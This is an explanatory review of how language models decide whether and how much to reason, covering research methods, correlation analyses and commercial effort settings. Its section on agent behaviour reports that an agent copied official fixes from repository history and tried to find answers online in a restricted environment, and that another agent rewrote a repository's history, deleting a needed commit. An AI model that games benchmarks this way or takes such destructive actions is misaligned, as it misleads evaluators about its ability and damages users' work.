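The developers suggest that the larger model has enough knowledge to solve many of the problems directly, while the smaller one uses reasoning to make up for its limits. Scores from ordinary chat models of the same sizes are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 51.0% of MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 77.0%, so a small model has many more errors for reasoning to correct. Fewer problems can meet HGPO's margin when direct answers are already good. However, the comparison covers only two models, and they also differed in how often they reasoned before reinforcement learning.

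Tu and colleagues report a similar pattern across models and datasets. Their stronger models reasoned less often than their weaker ones and were still more accurate.

Because difficulty depends on the model, it is risky to let one model judge it for another. Fang and colleagues tested a router in which a separate 7-billion-parameter model assessed each question and sent it to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. The router chose reasoning for 46.7% of AIME problems, 25.0% of MATH-500, 5.6% of Minerva Algebra and 2.4% of GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order for *Thinkless*, but the router sent more than half of the AIME problems to the ordinary model, which seldom solves them. Accuracy on AIME was 16.7% with the router, compared with 27.3% for *Thinkless*. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the router lacking information about what the two models could do.

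### Comparing subjects by rank

Lou and colleagues tested *AdaCoT* on 15 benchmarks, which allows a comparison across subjects. The ranks and correlations below are new calculations from their published figures.

The table ranks the benchmarks from 1 to 15 by the second version's reasoning rate, by difficulty, and by gain. A rank of 15 means the highest reasoning rate, the greatest difficulty (the lowest score without reasoning), or the largest gain (the difference between the two comparison models). The two AIME sets tie with a reasoning rate of 100%, so each gets a rank of 14.5 for that rate.

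| Benchmark | Reasoning rate | Difficulty | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| SysBench | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SuperGPQA | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| KOR-Bench | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| MATH | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| LiveBench | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| ProcBench | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| GPQA diamond | 12 | 3 | 4 |
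| OlympiadBench | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.5 | 11 | 15 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.5 | 14 | 14 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If S is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks and n is the number of benchmarks, then

ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

For difficulty and reasoning rate, S is 530.5, so ρ = 1 − 3,183 / 3,360, or about 0.05. For the gain and reasoning rate, S is 144.5, and ρ is about 0.74. How badly a model does on a benchmark without reasoning therefore barely predicts how often *AdaCoT* reasons on it, while how much reasoning helps is a much better predictor.

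SimpleQA, which is the hardest benchmark and has the lowest reasoning rate, affects the first figure most, contributing 196 of the 530.5. Leaving out both factual-recall sets raises the correlation with difficulty to 0.28 and lowers the correlation with the gain to 0.61. The gain still correlates more strongly, but much of its advantage comes from those two sets.

The same table also shows why difficulty predicts the reasoning rate within maths. The benchmarks, from easiest to hardest, are MATH, OlympiadBench (which includes some physics), AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The reasoning rate never falls from one to the next, and the gain from reasoning rises with difficulty, except that it is nearly the same on the two AIME sets. Difficulty stops predicting the rate when the comparison includes subjects where a model makes many errors that reasoning can't correct.

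The result does not depend on using the second version. The table below gives the same correlations for each of the four versions and for the model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correlation of rate with difficulty | Correlation of rate with gain |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| First version | −0.01 | 0.72 |
| Second version | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Third version | 0.28 | 0.70 |
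| Fourth version | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The result also holds when the gain is measured as the share of errors that reasoning removes, rather than in points. The correlation between that share and the second version's rate is 0.80.

### Two benchmarks that do not fit

GPQA diamond and SysBench account for 100 of the 144.5 total in the calculation for the gain. The second version reasoned often on GPQA diamond despite a small gain, and seldom on SysBench despite a larger one.

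GPQA's biology, physics and chemistry questions look demanding whether or not reasoning helps, and *AdaCoT*'s labelling instructions favoured reasoning on such questions. The model seems to have learned to reason on them without learning how little reasoning would improve its answers.

SysBench prompts may look like ordinary requests, which would explain why the model seldom reasoned on them. The never-reasoning model's weak direct answers probably also inflate the gain. A smaller gain would bring SysBench closer to the general pattern.

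### What the correlation can support

Fifteen benchmarks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of tasks, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.35 to 0.9 for the correlation with the gain and from −0.5 to 0.55 for the correlation with difficulty. But Lou and colleagues chose well-known tests, five of them mainly maths or programming contests, so the sample is not random. All the rates also come from one family of models.

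The gain is also approximate, because training the models separately can shift scores by a few points. On AIME, the second version always reasoned, yet it scored 1.3 and 5.7 points higher than the always-reasoning model. Differences of this size are enough to change the ranking of several benchmarks with small gains.

The labels are a more serious problem. The correlation with the gain was already 0.72 after fine-tuning, when the model had only imitated examples that another model had sorted, and the later training with penalties hardly changed it. The rates after fine-tuning also predict the second version's rates better than the gain does, with a correlation of 0.87. Without the two recall sets, the correlations are 0.80 for the rates after fine-tuning and 0.61 for the gain.

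*AdaCoT* therefore shows that the model's reasoning rates follow the gain fairly well, but not that the model learned the gain through trial and error. The auxiliary model's judgements about which prompts need reasoning may have produced most of the pattern. *Thinkless* avoids this problem because its fine-tuning examples included both modes for every prompt, but its tests cover only maths.

### Judging a problem before answering it

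A model can match its reasoning to a question only if it can tell something about the question from the prompt. One possible signal is the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, measured this with entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is its probability. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The team gave models 300 maths problems at each of a range of difficulty ratings, sampled ten reasoned solutions to each problem, and averaged the entropy over all tokens.

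Entropy was high on easy problems, fell by 22% to 25% on problems of medium difficulty, and rose again on hard ones. The team interprets the high entropy on easy problems as overthinking, in which a model explores unnecessary alternatives. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next word as well as about the answer, so it may also be high because easy problems have more good ways to write the solution.

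Either way, a rule that adds reasoning whenever entropy is high would add it to many problems the model already solves. This kind of entropy can also be measured only after the model has started to reason, which is too late for a control token at the start of the response.

Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to assign each question to one of three strategies, based on the model's internal state just after it has processed the question. The training labels come from the model's earlier attempts. With one set of thresholds, a question is labelled "normal" if the model solved it at least 85% of the time with an average entropy of 0.35 or less, "hard" if the model solved it less than 60% of the time, and "easy" otherwise. A question solved 90% of the time would be normal at an entropy of 0.30 but easy at 0.40.

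The predictor reduced token use by 22.4% on Qwen3-4B and by about 10% on two other models compared with using the normal strategy throughout, with similar or better accuracy. It also worked on science and general-knowledge tests, although it was trained only on maths problems. A simpler linear predictor was about three points less accurate on average. The model's internal state therefore contains useful information about difficulty before the model writes anything. But all three strategies allow some reasoning, so the experiment does not test whether the same information could be used to choose between reasoning and answering directly.

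Li, Hou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Thinking*, predict a different quantity from the same point in the computation: self-consistency, or how often several reasoned attempts at a question reach the same answer. They found that questions with low self-consistency needed longer reasoning, and trained an adapter called Sonata to predict self-consistency from the model's last layer and set a reasoning budget accordingly. On four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Sonata reduced reasoning tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy, while adding less than 0.1% to the computation.

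Low agreement does not always mean that more reasoning will help. A model that never learned someone's birthplace may guess a different town each time, however long it reasons. The five benchmarks that Li, Hou and colleagues used cover maths, science and programming, and none tests simple factual recall. Sonata's success is good evidence that models can anticipate difficulty, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a hard calculation from a missing fact.

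### Finding errors that reasoning can repair

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a long sum wrong and the same chance of getting an obscure date wrong. A perfect predictor of errors would give both questions the same probability of error. But if reasoning would correct 40% of the wrong sums and only 2% of the wrong dates, it would raise accuracy by 24 points on the sum and about one point on the date.

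Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, tested this distinction on GSM8K and MATH-500. They stopped a model's reasoning every 256 tokens and made it answer. From each stopping point, they also ran four separate continuations, letting the model reason for another 256 tokens before answering. They then compared the answers to see whether the extra reasoning had corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a correct one.

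| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

If q is the chance that the current answer is wrong, continuing to reason changes Qwen3-8B's expected accuracy by 0.266q − 0.014(1 − q). Ignoring the extra tokens used, continuing is worthwhile when q is above about 5%, or about 9% for the DeepSeek model. These figures are averages, and the team wanted to know whether a model could identify the particular errors that more reasoning would fix.

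The best available signal for picking out repairable errors was whether the model had given the same answer at its last few stops. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this signal scored 0.66 for Qwen3-8B and 0.67 for the DeepSeek model. Chu and colleagues used such signals to decide which problems should get more tokens, but their methods did little better than methods that only estimated which answers were wrong.

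Repairable errors seem to differ consistently from other errors, because the outcomes of some continuations predicted the outcome of a separate continuation from the same point. Using those outcomes to allocate tokens improved results on the DeepSeek model, but the improvement on Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. A deployed model could not use this method because it requires the correct answers. The lightweight predictors tested missed most of the information that the outcomes provided.

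Chu and colleagues studied whether to continue reasoning rather than whether to start, and they tested only maths. Many maths errors are repairable, which may be why predicting errors worked nearly as well as predicting repairs. The difference between the two should matter more on a mixture of maths and factual questions, which they did not test.

### Asking the model to assess the question

Another approach is to have the model write down its judgement, as *AdaCoT*'s meta-reasoning variant did. The written assessment raised the F1 score on the 1,000 everyday prompts from 0.750 to 0.840. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

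F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The improvement came from recall, which rose from 0.616 to 0.762, while precision fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.935. The model had been answering too many complex prompts directly, and the assessment helped it recognise more of them. Reinforcement learning later achieved a similar improvement without the extra tokens, raising F1 to 0.814 in the second version of *AdaCoT*.

Agreement with the labels does not show that the model could predict where reasoning would help. Like the question about the tallest mountain, another of the team's examples suggests that the model's written assessment of difficulty can depend on the user's wording. The user asked the model to imagine what Li Shimin, later a Tang emperor, might have written on the night he seized power. The model first described the question as complex and reasoned at length. When the user added an instruction to answer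 directly, the model did so, but it described the same question as relatively simple.

### Comparisons with human response times

The time people spend on a problem is a measure of difficulty that does not depend on a model's accuracy. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues compared this time with the length of a model's reasoning. In four areas of reasoning, the model wrote more on the problems that took people longer. This held both among problems of the same kind and across different kinds. MIT News reported in 2025 that the study had appeared in *PNAS*.

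For the full set of seven tasks, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response times within a task and 0.97 across tasks. The correlation across tasks is very high, but it is based on only seven points.

This result and the weak link between difficulty and reasoning rate in *AdaCoT* do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, so the human study measures only how long it reasons. Response time also reflects a different kind of difficulty from a low chance of success. A person can quickly say that they don't know when an obscure treaty was signed, but needs time to do a long addition even if they always get it right. Response time may therefore be closer to the number of steps a problem requires, which is also what makes written reasoning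 useful. The human study did not check this against factual recall, since all its tasks involved reasoning.

Hu and Wang summarise three criticisms of the original study. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning for "2 + 2", and concluded that length may reflect a learned habit of verbosity. Y. Hu argued that the written reasoning may not represent the computation that produces the answer. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as a bird and a car might.

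De Varda and colleagues replied that they claimed a similarity in how effort matches a problem's demands, not in the underlying mechanism. One of them had already told the McGovern Institute that the models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't happen in language.

Hu and Wang then ran their own test of two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting, and correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared harder and easier versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain as general verbosity.

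The stable correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, high and low effort produced almost the same number of tokens. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training determines how a model distributes its reasoning below that limit. Their statistical tests favoured no effect of effort on the correlation, but not conclusively.

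They also cite an experiment relevant to how training creates this pattern, in which researchers fine-tuned smaller models to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The smaller models had copied the style of long reasoning but didn't learn as well when to use it. AutoThink's starting model had also learned by imitation, and its choice of mode showed no link to difficulty until it was trained with reinforcement learning.

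### Problems that are too hard

Under the break-even rule, the ideal reasoning rate falls again on questions so hard that reasoning seldom helps. The maths experiments show little sign of this drop. *Thinkless* reasoned on every AIME problem, though it got only 27.3% right. AutoThink reasoned most on the levels where its starting model had failed most often even when it reasoned.

Their rewards help explain this, because both favour reasoning on questions that the model usually gets wrong, even when reasoning helps little or not at all. HGPO's fixed margin should discourage reasoning on problems the model cannot solve, but the results by difficulty level cover only MATH-500, and its 7-billion-parameter model could solve most of those problems.

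*DiffAdapt* builds the fall into its design rather than having the model learn it. Its strategy for hard problems allows half as many tokens as the normal one, because Liu, Hu and colleagues expected the model to fail on most of these problems however long it reasoned. This risks losing correct answers, since a question counts as hard under the thresholds above even if the model solves it half the time, and some of those solutions may need more tokens than the strategy allows.

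Some evidence suggests that models reduce their effort on harder problems without such a limit. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research in which models did so on a benchmark of 40 initial tasks. The researchers then trained models to spend about as long on a combined problem as on its parts in total, which also improved other properties they had not trained directly. They did not test proprietary models. Writing less on a harder problem could be sensible if the problem is hopeless, but it could also mean giving up on one that longer reasoning would have solved. Length alone cannot distinguish the two cases without a measure of how much reasoning helps on each problem.

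*AdaCoT* on SimpleQA is still the clearest case of a model skipping reasoning on very hard questions. But the model may have skipped it because the labelling instructions classed direct recall as a task that needs no reasoning, rather than because it was predicting that reasoning would fail.

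## How commercial models decide when to reason

In commercial products, whether a response includes explicit reasoning can depend on the model, the user's settings and sometimes a router. The companies describe how this works on their websites but give few measurements there. The most detailed measurements come from an October 2026 study of eight models at several effort settings.

### Claude's choice for each request

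According to Anthropic, Claude may answer a simple factual question directly but reason through a multi-step maths problem or a difficult bug in the same conversation. The main control over this is the effort setting, which the company describes as soft guidance.

| Effort setting | Documented behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low | Skips reasoning on simple tasks |
| Medium | Reasons moderately and may skip it on simple queries |
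| High | Reasons on most requests that benefit from it |
| Extra high | Reasons more readily and in more depth than at high |
| Maximum | Reasons most readily, with no constraint on length |

The defaults and the option to turn reasoning off differ between models, as Anthropic's *Effort* sets out:

| Model | Default effort | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
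| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the reasoning before the model starts to respond, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |

Opus 5 defaulted to high effort, so the model may reason less often when an application moves to Opus 5.5 without specifying an effort setting. On Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, adaptive thinking is "always on", meaning only that developers can't disable it. Claude can still skip reasoning on a particular request at any effort setting.

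When Claude uses tools, the application sends it a new request after each tool result. Anthropic reports that Claude typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a user's message. It can skip reasoning in requests that only process tool results, even at the two highest settings. Reasoning per request also tends to fall as a conversation grows longer.

Like KAT-V1's, Claude's reasoning rate on an agent task therefore depends on how many routine steps the task has. The same model could have a much higher rate on a test of single questions.

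Prompt wording also affects when Claude reasons. Developers can tell it in the system prompt to reason only when this will meaningfully improve the answer, or they can add "Please think hard before responding" to a single message. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording. Telling Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its reasoning.

Earlier documentation described more frequent reasoning. In May 2026, AWS stated that Claude would "almost always think" at high effort, then the default, while a table on the same page listed it as always thinking at that setting. A newer version of the AWS documentation, which covers the Claude 5.5 models, still lists Claude as always thinking at high effort, which contradicts Anthropic's account. The difference could reflect a change in the models or just more careful wording, and only measured rates could show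 which.

### From automatic routing to user choice in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, describing it in its *Model Release Notes* as "a single auto-switching system". A router sent prompts to either a faster model or a reasoning model, though paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

Besides routing by difficulty, OpenAI used the router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, after training GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations better, the company began sending them to that faster model instead. The share of conversations a router sent to reasoning models could therefore change for reasons unrelated to how much reasoning helped.

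In 2026, TechRadar described a version of the ChatGPT menu that still had automatic selection, on by default. Around June, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could switch a complex request to Thinking even when the user had selected Instant. By July, Raschka could no longer find GPT-5's Auto mode in the interface and thought it had probably been "more miss than hit".

Around August, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both Instant responses and deeper reasoning on its Plus and Pro plans. According to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Instant no longer switched to a higher thinking level by itself on those plans. Asking it to "think harder" did not change the level either, although ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

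In late November, OpenAI listed the available levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, depending on the plan. Free users can select Think for harder questions. Business customers have a separate setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. Most individual subscribers therefore now choose whether to use reasoning, which a router used to decide.

Developers using OpenAI's API choose an effort setting, from "none" to "max". OpenAI allows "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reports that, within a setting, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones. This describes how much the models reason, not whether they reason at all. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also has low and high effort settings, which Lin and colleagues compared in *CaveBench*.

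### How developers train effort settings

An effort setting works because the model has been trained to respond to it. Hallie (2026), who works on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that Anthropic sends the setting to the model alongside the prompt and trains the model to behave differently at each level. Hallie does not describe the rewards used in that training. OpenAI has not published its method either, so Raschka's account relies mainly on open-weight models.

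Developers can fine-tune a model on examples that pair each effort label with the desired amount of reasoning. They can also include the label in prompts during reinforcement learning and vary the price of reasoning with it. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, uses the second approach. Its effort setting is a number from 0 to 1, which Thinking Machines sets to 0.9 by default in its software for building prompts. Raschka infers a reward of roughly this form:

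reward = task score − λ(e) · (number of tokens)

Here e is the effort setting and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which is higher at low effort. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens at high effort and 0.2 at low effort. The penalty for 3,000 tokens of reasoning is then 0.06 at high effort and 0.60 at low effort. Reasoning raises accuracy by 0.45 on the middling question from the break-even table, so it is worthwhile at high effort but not at low effort. The model could respond to the higher penalty by skipping the reasoning or by shortening it. The AdaptThink experiments with a length penalty showed that penalizing each token may not lead a model to leave its reasoning block empty.

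The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a stricter rule. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that exceeded its token budget earned −1. Suppose a short response always fits the budget and is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Suppose also that a longer response is right 90% of the time but exceeds the budget 30% of the time, whether or not it is right. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.33, so the model earns more by keeping its response short.

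Moonshot trained separate models for low, high and maximum effort in each of three areas: general tasks, general agents and coding agents. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. DeepSeek also combined separately trained versions to make V4, and penalised length more for high effort than for maximum effort. Nvidia first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium-effort mode by having it imitate another model, then used that mode on about 2.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts.

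Some of these models also have a mode with an empty reasoning block, but the user or application selects that mode, so training mainly teaches the models to follow a setting.

### Eight models at several effort settings

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested four commercial models and four open ones. Most of the researchers work at Together AI, a company that hosts open models. They used four benchmarks:

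- AIME 2026, with 30 maths problems and ten attempts at each.
- GPQA diamond, with 198 science questions and four attempts at each.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line tasks and one attempt at each.
- SWE-Bench Pro, from which they took 44 software repair tasks, with one attempt at each.

In the last two, the model works as an agent over many steps. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains the repository's history, where an agent can sometimes find the official fix, so the team also ran a corrected version that removed this history and restricted internet access.

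The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for six of the eight models, at low effort and at the highest setting tested. The highest setting was extra high for the GPT and Claude models, which were too expensive to test at maximum effort, and maximum for the other two.

| Model | AIME | GPQA diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
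| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |

Higher effort usually raised average scores, and the evidence is strongest on maths and science, where each question had several runs. On 44 software tasks, a fall from 56.8% to 50.0% is a difference of three tasks.

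Turning reasoning off did not always give the lowest score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with thinking disabled and 72.3% at low effort. The difference could be chance, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. Claude may also have worked through the problems in its visible answers when thinking was disabled, whereas low effort discourages all tokens, including those in the answer.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

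On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at their highest setting on at least one task that they had solved at their lowest. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's setting from high to extra high, it solved five new tasks but failed on eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

The model may have lost those eight tasks by chance, not because extra reasoning made it worse at them. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 89 tasks, whatever its effort setting. The chance that it solves a particular task on one run and fails on the next is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so on average it would lose about 14 tasks and gain about 14, even though effort had no effect. If each of 13 changed tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five happens about 58% of the time.

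Repeated runs reduce this problem but do not remove it. Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks at the extra high setting that it had not solved at high, but failed 12 that it had. A model with a 30% chance of success on each run would fail all four about a quarter of the time. The team reports that such reversals occur about as often as expected by chance and does not treat them as established declines.

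The scoring rules could also have lowered models' scores at high effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if its solution passed the tests.

### Extra cost on tasks already solved

Effort has a much clearer effect on cost. Sun and colleagues compared each model's costs only on tasks that it solved at every effort setting. On these Terminal-Bench tasks, raising effort from low to extra high multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase across all the models and benchmarks was 42-fold.

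Random variation is unlikely to explain this. On DeepSWE, average cost on such tasks rose with every step up in effort for all five models analyzed. From low to extra high effort, it rose 4.2-fold for Sol and 5.2-fold for Sonnet 5.

Hallie wrote that Claude generally does not use needless extra tokens on simple tasks at higher effort, and that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training. Sun and colleagues' results count against a strong version of that claim. Sonnet 5 had solved their tasks at low effort for a fraction of the cost, although the tasks were not necessarily simple.

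Much of the extra cost came from longer sessions rather than longer reasoning. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol averaged 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high effort. Each call reprocesses the session's history, so the charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

For the same reason, turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, which made the sessions without reasoning 4.6 times as expensive. An agent's total computation can therefore rise even when its reasoning rate drops to zero.

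### Changes in how agents work

Higher effort also led agents to use different methods. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. In the corrected environment, it scored 59.1% at both settings, so finding existing answers may account for most of its apparent gain from effort. It still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at extra high, compared with 9.1% at low effort.

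Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the actions in sampled sessions from both agent benchmarks. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher of the two effort settings compared. This was true both for tasks they solved at both settings and for tasks they failed at both, so more checking did not necessarily change the result.

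In one task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At lower effort, it passed. At maximum effort, it did more checking but failed because it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the test required.

### Asking a model to set its own effort

If models could predict how much reasoning a task needed, they could avoid much of the extra cost. Sun and colleagues gave models a task description and asked them to choose the lowest reasoning setting at which they could solve it. Overall, this did no better than assigning settings at random.

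The test was narrow because the models had to answer without attempting the task or explaining their choice. However, the small predictor in *DiffAdapt* found useful information about difficulty in a model's internal state, so models may have information they do not use when asked for a quick judgement.

Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only after a failure worked better. On Terminal-Bench, this strategy gave Sol a success rate of 88.6%, compared with 83.0% when it used extra high throughout, and cost 17.4% less. Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two attempts at low effort, 76.8% with low then extra high, and 79.9% with two at extra high. Two attempts at extra high cost about 60% more than low then extra high. All of these strategies need a reliable way to check the answer, which many everyday requests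 lack.

### What outsiders can measure

Sun and colleagues measured success, tokens and cost, but not the share of responses with a reasoning block. Developers can measure that share on Claude, because Anthropic's responses show whether there is a thinking block and how many tokens it used. OpenAI hides the text of its models' reasoning but reports the number of reasoning tokens to developers.

Around June 2026, OpenAI noted that when ChatGPT routed an Instant request to Thinking, it might not show users any thinking if the reasoning was brief. Users who counted visible thinking would therefore have underestimated how often the model reasoned.

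Outsiders also can't see the rewards or most of the data used to train the leading commercial models, and they know little about how often these models reason on different tasks in live use. ByteDance is a partial exception because it has published Seed1.6's reasoning rates on benchmarks and traffic figures for *AdaCoT*. If Claude answers a factual question directly, an outsider can't tell whether training rewarded it for skipping unhelpful reasoning or gave it examples that treated such questions as simple.

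Any measured rate may also become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on February 4.
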